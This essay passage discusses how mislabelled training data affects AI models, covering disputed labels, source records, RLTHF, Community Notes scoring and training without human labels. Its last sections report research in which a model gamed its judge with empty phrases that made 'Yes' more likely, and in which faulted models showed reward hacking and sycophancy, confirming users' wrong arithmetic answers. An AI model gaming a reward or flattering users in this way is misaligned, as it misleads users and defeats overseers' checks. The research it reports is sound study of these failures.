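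Using an AI judge can also hide disagreement between labellers. In the same study, a judge model picked a winner in 74% of the disputed pairs in one dataset, about as often as in the pairs on which labellers clearly agreed.

For questions of fact, a developer could add a third label, "disputed". In the example about whether COVID-19 is airborne, the model answered "no" six times, "yes" once and "scientists don't yet agree" once. With the WHO's position as the key, the last of these answers got an advantage of −1.73. If the key had been "disputed" and only that answer had received a reward of 1, GRPO would have given it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

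The "disputed" label is easy to abuse. The aspirin manufacturer that wanted its chatbot to call the link to Reye's syndrome unproven would readily mark it disputed. A sensible rule would allow the label only when experts can cite serious evidence on both sides. There seems to be no published experiment that trains a model with such a label on questions of fact. Zhang and colleagues' results come from preferences, where much of the disagreement is about taste.

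### Evidence and dates

None of these methods would have prevented a label that every expert agreed on but that later turned out to be wrong. To be able to find such labels again, the developer could store the date, the expert's source and a sentence of reasoning with each label. When the WHO recommended a malaria vaccine in October 2021, a search for older labels that cited its malaria advice would have found the ones to review. A search for labels based on its March 2020 post about COVID-19 would also have found labels on claims about windows and masks that never mentioned the WHO.

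Labels in fast-moving subjects could also have an expiry date, after which an expert checks them again. A label on a claim about the recommended treatment for a cancer might need checking every year, but a label on a claim about which organ makes insulin doesn't need an expiry date.

Writing down a source might add a minute or two to each label, which is a lot if labellers have only three minutes. The benefit is hard to measure, and no study seems to have tried. But the case for recording sources doesn't depend much on an experiment, because a developer can't correct labels that it can't find. After correcting a label, the developer still has to retrain the model.

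### Sending only doubtful cases to experts

Experts' time is expensive, so it makes sense to spend it where mistakes are most likely. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to find those places in two large sets of preference comparisons:

1. GPT-4o labelled every pair of answers.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then ranked the pairs by how strongly it agreed with each label.
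3. They reversed the labels with which the reward model disagreed most strongly, and sent the next most doubtful ones for human labelling.
4. They trained a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the labels that looked safest.
5. They repeated the process for several rounds.

A reward model's predictions can contradict some of its own training labels, because the model learns general patterns and a wrong label often conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data.

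Human labels for only 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's collection of conversations raised accuracy from 74.7%, with GPT-4o's labels, to 89.6%. On OpenAI's Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less. Targeting made the improvement per human label 15.9 times as large on the conversations and 5.3 times as large on the summaries. Anthropic's collection has about 161,000 pairs, so at ten minutes each, labelling 6% would take about 1,600 hours instead of almost 27,000 for all of them.

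The test was easier than it sounds, because Xu and colleagues changed the human labels before treating them as the truth. They took the labels from existing datasets and reversed those that disagreed with a reward model trained on the same data. This changed 25% of the labels on the conversations and 20% on the summaries. The reversals seem to have removed more errors than they added, since a chatbot trained on the changed labels did better. But they also brought the labels closer to what a reward model would predict, which favours a method built around reward models. The study doesn't show how the method would do against fresh judgements by experts.

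A bigger problem for true/false labels is that the method finds labels that conflict with the rest of the data, so it misses those that repeat a popular misconception. The 1970 label on aspirin would have looked safe, so no expert would have checked it. Xu and colleagues do have people check some of the safest-looking labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data.

A developer could reduce this risk by also sending experts a random sample of the confident labels. If the experts check 300 and find no mistakes, the developer can be 95% sure that fewer than about 1% of the confident labels are wrong, provided the experts don't share the misconception.

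### Judges from outside

A developer's own experts may share the company's views, or at least have a reason to go along with them. One alternative is to use judgements from people the company didn't select or pay. The largest example is Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and other volunteers rate how helpful they are. X shows a note widely only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

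The scoring program works out who usually disagrees from the ratings themselves. In simplified form, it fits this formula to all of them:

- predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The viewpoint term accounts for high ratings that come from only one side, so a note's quality score rises only if both sides like it. A thousand supporters on one side therefore can't get a note approved, though they could in a majority vote.

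This should catch errors that lean towards one political side, which xAI's instructions to its tutors could easily have introduced. It won't catch errors that both sides make, such as mistaken opinions about aspirin in 1970, which had nothing to do with politics. It may also reject true statements. If one side refuses to accept who won an election, a correct note about the result is unlikely to qualify. And raters may find a false note helpful, especially when they don't know the subject.

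AI now writes some Community Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a version of the program in which an experienced note writer flags a post and a language model drafts the note. The draft needs at least five ratings before the program scores it, and raters can suggest changes. The note's status locks after two weeks without a change. A note that said in March 2020 that COVID-19 wasn't airborne could therefore have kept its status long after the evidence contradicted it.

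Researchers have also turned the ratings into training data. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback, with a reward model that predicts how different types of users would rate a note. This is better than predicting one overall score because the developer can reward notes that appeal to every type of user. By September 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) described a version of Grok trained on what raters had found helpful. This version can decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading, and a separate model filters out notes that are unlikely to qualify.

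The volunteers cost X very little, and it's hard for a company to steer thousands of people with opposing views. But training on their ratings brings back the problem Wen and colleagues studied. A model rewarded for notes that people find helpful may learn to write notes that persuade both sides, whether or not the notes are true. Experts could test for this by checking a sample of successful notes against evidence the raters didn't see.

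### Training without human labels

Because people make labelling errors, a developer might prefer to do without their labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics by asking a judge model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward increased with the probability that the judge assigned to "Yes". In the main experiment, the model being trained was its own judge.

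At first this raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly the accuracy of a model trained with the real answer key. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed even as the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made "Yes" more likely.

Adding three other judge models didn't prevent the collapse. The model being trained found phrases that worked on most of them, much as a confident tone can sway a panel of labellers. Showing the judge the right answer to some of the questions did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers to 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%. This is good news for developers who can afford only a few excellent labels, although the experiment used problems that the model could mostly learn to solve anyway.

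The question put to the judge also matters. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the right answer in each problem during training and replaced it with a random one in testing. A model trained with the answer key learned to justify whatever answer it saw, and so did one trained with a judge that was asked "Is the answer correct?" When the judge was asked instead whether the solution followed logically from the question, the model got more than 80% right despite the false hints. Even a correct answer key doesn't show how the model reached its answer, so it can help to judge the reasoning as well.

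Another approach trains a model to give the same answer across repeated attempts or different wordings, on the theory that mistakes vary more than correct answers do. FactTune used this idea to score claims without Wikipedia. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They created 108 models with deliberate faults, then measured whether consistency training made each fault better or worse.

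Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, and broad misconduct of the kind that Betley and colleagues discovered fell in 72%. But sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. The sycophantic models would confirm a user's wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem, and training usually made them do this more.

Africa and Mani think this is because sycophancy is consistent. A sycophantic model praises and agrees in much the same way every time, while a model that cheats on tests does so differently from one attempt to the next. A control experiment supports part of this explanation. When models were trained on one of their own answers to each question, not selected for consistency, reward hacking still fell but sycophancy hardly changed.

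Consistency training would probably also strengthen a false belief that a model holds firmly, since such a belief is consistent too, but the study didn't test this. The researchers had put faults in the models they studied, so ordinary chatbots may respond differently. The average effect on sycophancy was close to zero in Llama models that had already had instruction training, compared with a rise of about 20 percentage points in the base models. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.
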